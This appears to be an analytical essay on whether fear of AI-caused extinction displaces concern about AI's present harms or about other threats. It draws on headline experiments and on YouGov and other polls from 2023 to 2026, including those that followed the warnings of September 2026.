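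Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction stories fail to hold the public's attention partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the subject concerns them personally. If so, even long exposure to these stories may not crowd out much concern about AI's present harms. However, they are campaigners looking for messages that work better, which is a separate question from whether the old messages reduced that concern.

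Another limitation is that the headline experiments' questions about capability, likelihood and impact measured beliefs about AI rather than worry. In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about feelings toward AI and support for policies to govern it, but they report no coefficients for either in their article. People also rated each problem separately, so the results could miss a drop in priority that would appear if people could choose only a few problems.

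Another objection is that the control group read nothing, while in real life a story about extinction often takes the place of some other story. Suppose people rate their concern about biased software at 7.0 after reading nothing, 7.4 after reading about bias and 7.1 after reading about extinction. The extinction story would have slightly raised concern, but an editor who ran it instead of the story about bias would leave readers 0.3 points less concerned. To test this, researchers need to compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate risks. One commentator read the published chart as showing that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate risks at least as much as headlines about those risks did. If that reading is correct, this objection fails as well.

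According to the article's title, talk of extinction does not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Three experiments with headlines can support little more than this weaker claim. They make it unlikely that such talk quickly distracts individuals by much, but they don't test whether it leads legislators or funders to neglect present harms. No other team appears to have repeated them.

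### Whether fear of AI displaces concern about other threats

The finite pool of worry hypothesis applies to every threat a person worries about, so fear of AI catastrophe could also reduce worry about war or the climate. In Noema, Richards and co-authors similarly expect that treating AI extinction as a global priority would distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

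Measuring whether reading about AI extinction reduces people's worry about a pandemic would test the hypothesis better than comparing two worries about AI. When people read that AI may destroy humanity, distrust of the technology can raise both their fear of extinction and their concern about biased software, which could hide any limit on worry. Distrust of AI gives them much less reason to worry more about a pandemic, so if worry is limited, a drop in that worry should be easier to detect.

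Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including the "importance of other societal issues", but their article reports no result for that one. If those importance ratings fell in the extinction group, that would be the first experimental sign that fear of AI displaces concern about other threats. If they stayed level, that would count against the broader warning in Noema, though people can still call the climate important while worrying about it less.

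## Whether outside events have lowered worry about AI catastrophe since 2023

No panel survey appears to have tested whether people worry less about AI catastrophe when something else worries them more.

The closest evidence comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers 1,241 Americans who answered in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The center didn't ask them about extinction or any rival worry, but it did ask what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. The share who expected a negative effect fell by 1.4 points, well within what chance could produce. Attention to AI also barely changed, with the share of the full sample who had heard at least a moderate amount about it going from 78% to 76%. But opposition to new data centers nearby rose by 12.5 points among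 the same people, so a survey of this size can detect a real change in opinion.

That leaves polls that put the same question to a new sample each time, which can show only how average worry changed.

### One question from 2023 to 2026

Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, a research website that charts long-term trends. The most useful polling series comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

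| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 37% | 1,132 |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a one-question poll that YouGov repeated that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the figure for late 2024. The last three figures come from longer surveys about AI, reported in YouGov (2025) for March 2025, a YouGov article for June, and YouGov (2026) for the following spring.

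A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 could barely be chance on its own, but the next figure was even higher. By spring 2026, Americans were about as worried as they had been three years earlier.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, the increase among them alone would add about five points to the national figure.

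A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question is ambiguous. Someone who says she is "concerned" may mean that extinction is likely, or only that it would be terrible. Like other faults in ratings, this ambiguity affects the level of reported concern more than the trend.

### What should have happened at each date

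Americans had plenty of other things to worry about in these years. The three views imply different effects of those events on worry about AI, assuming nothing else changed.

| Poll | Competing events | If worry is limited | If only attention is limited | If worry spreads | Concern about AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Presidential election | Fall | No change | Rise | Fell from 43% to 36% |
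| March 2025 | Tariffs on Canada and Mexico | Fall | No change | Rise | About level, at 37% |
| June 2025 | Much wider tariffs, bombing of Iran | Fall | No change | Rise | Rose to 43% |
| September 2026 | War with Iran, midterm campaign | Fall | No change | Rise | Far above 2023 among liberals, about level among conservatives |

Each view is right about at least one date but not all of them, so something besides these events must have influenced worry about AI. News about AI itself is the obvious candidate.

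The June 2025 result fits the finite pool of worry hypothesis worst. More people were worried about AI in June than in March, although under the hypothesis the events between the two surveys should have left them less worry to spare. American tariffs on Canada and Mexico had already taken effect on March 4, the day before the March interviews began. In April, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and on June 22, five days before the June interviews, American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

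Inflation is an even worse explanation for the changes in worry about AI. American inflation was about 5% in April 2023, a little over 3% that November and under 3% in late 2024. If inflation had been using up people's worry, they should have worried least about AI at the start of the series, but that is when they worried most. People do resent high prices long after inflation slows, but that doesn't explain why worry about AI recovered in 2025.

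It is hard to know how much worry the war with Iran added. YouGov (2026) found in late July that 82% of Americans were concerned about Iran having nuclear weapons, but 85% were concerned about North Korea, with which the United States was not at war. People evidently report high concern about any hostile country with nuclear weapons, so the 82% figure is not evidence that the war had used up anyone's capacity for worry.

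AI meanwhile stayed low among people's priorities, according to the top-two question in The Argument's early summer 2026 poll. Steady worry and low priority together are roughly what one would expect if attention is limited but worry is not.

### The fall in late 2024

The drop in late 2024, when worry about AI reached its lowest level in the series, is the best candidate for displacement. A presidential campaign had dominated the news for much of the year, and almost half the voters had just lost an election that many of them had dreaded losing. If worry about politics had displaced worry about AI, we would expect a drop like this in the national figures.

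The figures would look the same if worry had fallen earlier, because the 43% and 36% readings are a year apart and the decline could have come at any time between them. Part of the change clearly came before the election year. The share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% that November, and was no higher in March 2025, at 22%.

The 2023 figures were also probably unusually high. YouGov first asked the question within two weeks of an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. It asked again three days after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Pollsters tend to ask about a subject while it is in the news, and people who have just read about a danger are likely to report more worry about it. No comparable event preceded the late 2024 survey, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. American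 concern about global warming may have declined in the same way after the publicity for *An Inconvenient Truth*.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 40%, while concern about extinction stayed almost level. Expecting harm is different from worrying about it, but people who had no worry left for AI would be unlikely to turn against it.

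If the election displaced worry about AI, it should have done so most among supporters of Kamala Harris, who lost. In March 2025, 29% of Harris voters described themselves as scared about advances in AI, compared with 17% of Trump voters, and 60% as concerned, compared with 44%. Harris voters clearly still had some fear of AI, but without figures from before the election, we can't rule out that they had become less scared.

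Worry about losing a job to AI may have been low at the same time. MarketingProfs reports that 72% of respondents in late 2024 were not concerned about it, so at most 28% were. YouGov found that 34% of workers were concerned in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. The figures may not be comparable, because MarketingProfs doesn't say that its 72% refers only to workers. If they are, people had become less worried about AI in general, as would be expected if AI had dropped out of the news. If the cause had been worry about money, people should have been at least as nervous about their jobs as before.

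Other possible causes of the fall include fading novelty, reassurance from companies and politicians, warnings that had not yet come true, and the change from one-question polls to long surveys.

Familiarity with chatbots is not a very convincing explanation for lower worry, because regular users were evidently no less worried than other people. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were still more concerned than others, at 49%. These surveys compared different people, so using AI may have calmed some of them.

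The election probably pushed AI out of the news for a while, which may have lowered worry a little. The idea that it used up people's capacity for worry is much less plausible, particularly because worry about AI returned in a year when there was more to fear.

Worry about present harms generally rose as worry about extinction returned. YouGov asked about the same fifteen possible effects of AI in March 2025 and spring 2026, and the share who were "very concerned" rose for thirteen of them. It rose from 47% to 57% for a decline in human oversight of decisions, and from 33% to 43% for damage to mental health. It fell by three points for lost jobs and one point for crime. In 2026 each person rated only ten of the effects, chosen at random, so the figures are a little less precise, but they show no sign that worry about extinction displaced worry about present harms.

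### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

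Several polls followed within weeks, and all found widespread fear:

- Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably about the same poll, put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds.
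- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not to stop it.
- Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned.
- YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the same week's warnings.

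The 28-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% from the spring does not mean worry rose by that much, because it is much easier to be concerned that AI *could potentially threaten* survival than that it *will cause* the end of the human race. Small changes of wording matter even within one company's polls. In February 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so, even though AI is a technology and the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern.

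Only the ideological breakdown uses the same wording before and after the summer, but it doesn't show how much of the liberal rise came in September. Some of the rise probably came earlier. In the February poll about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, so a partisan gap had apparently opened months before Coxon resigned. The gap was wide by late September, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

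This split is hard to reconcile with a limit on worry. American liberals spent 2025 and 2026 under a president most of them opposed, and presumably had more political worries than conservatives did. If those worries had competed with worry about AI, liberals should have become less concerned about extinction than conservatives, but they became much more concerned. Their political fears may have spread to AI, especially if they associated AI companies with the Trump administration. They may also have taken their views from politicians and commentators they trust, as Americans seem to have done on climate change after 2008. This second explanation would not require any link between political worries and worry about AI.

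The September polls also allow a rough test of the reverse possibility, that fear of catastrophe displaced everyday concerns about AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Even after three weeks of publicity about rogue AI, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

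No pollster appears to have repeated a question about extinction since September, so it is unknown whether this worry persisted through the midterm elections on November 3. On November 5, YouGov asked a different question, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), but answers to it have changed before while worry about extinction stayed level. A fall in worry by December would not prove that the election displaced it, since worry that rose after a burst of warnings would probably decline once the warnings were no longer recent, even without an election.

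### Whether worry follows the news

Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories about AI catastrophe that covers all these dates, so the evidence that worry follows coverage comes from only a few occasions. Worry was high in April 2023 and September 2026, when warnings about AI were prominent, and low three weeks after a presidential election. Franzen, who doesn't share the fear, wrote that anyone reading the September headlines could understandably think AI was about to wipe out humanity.

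Coverage explains the middle of the series less well. Concern rose by eight points between March 2025 and spring 2026, with no single obvious trigger. Perhaps stories about AI became steadily more common, or people responded to what the technology could do by then.

Polling when a subject is in the news can also exaggerate the connection. Two days after Coxon's resignation, for example, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). If pollsters ask mostly during bursts of publicity, they will record the peaks in worry and miss the quiet months.

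A proper test would need regular polls, monthly counts of news stories, and a measure of some rival worry. Let $A_t$ be the share of people worried about AI extinction in month $t$, $C_t$ the number of news stories about it, and $R_t$ the share worried about a rival threat such as a war. Then

$$A_t = a + b\,C_t + c\,R_t + e_t.$$

The coefficient $b$ is the effect of coverage, $c$ is the effect of the rival worry when coverage stays the same, and $e_t$ is everything else. As with the slope in a panel survey, $c$ should be negative if worry is limited and positive if it spreads. If only attention is limited, $c$ should be close to zero. The war could then lower worry about AI only indirectly, by pushing AI out of the news until people's fear faded.

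The six national figures are far too few to estimate these coefficients. Two or three years of monthly polls might be enough, if they included a serious crisis and a few months with little AI news.

### How AI differs from climate change

There are two reasons to expect worry about AI to respond to a crisis differently from worry about the climate.

Opinions about AI are newer and less settled than opinions about climate change. In the four-survey climate study, lasting differences between people accounted for 87% of the variation in worry, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 between one survey and the next. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was only 0.64, although the surveys were about four months apart. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different, but it suggests that many Americans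 have not made up their minds about AI.

Some of their answers also seem hard to reconcile. Android Central described an October 2025 poll in which 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while most thought it would destroy humanity one day. At least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. Most experts who fear extinction have in mind AI that surpasses human intelligence, though a less intelligent machine could conceivably destroy humanity too.

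Unsettled opinions can move in either direction, so a single resignation might raise worry about AI as easily as a war might lower it. Opinions about AI may also be settling along party lines, as opinions about climate change did decades ago. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 but 17 points apart by September 2026. Outside events will probably displace a worry less easily once it is part of someone's politics.

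The other difference is that people can worry about money because of AI, so a recession might raise fear of the technology. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Concern about extinction rose over roughly the same period.

So far, though, fear for one's own job and fear of extinction have been largely unrelated. In YouGov polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. Over the same years, concern about extinction fell by as much as ten points and then recovered almost completely. Concern about jobs should have fallen and recovered with it if worry spread easily between the two, or moved in the opposite direction if they competed.

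This may be because very few people have suffered personally. In spring 2026, only 2% of Americans told YouGov they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% knew nobody who had. Mass layoffs would give AI firsthand victims, which global warming lacked in 2008. The polls can't yet show how such layoffs would affect fear of extinction, because the United States has not had a recession since YouGov began asking about extinction.
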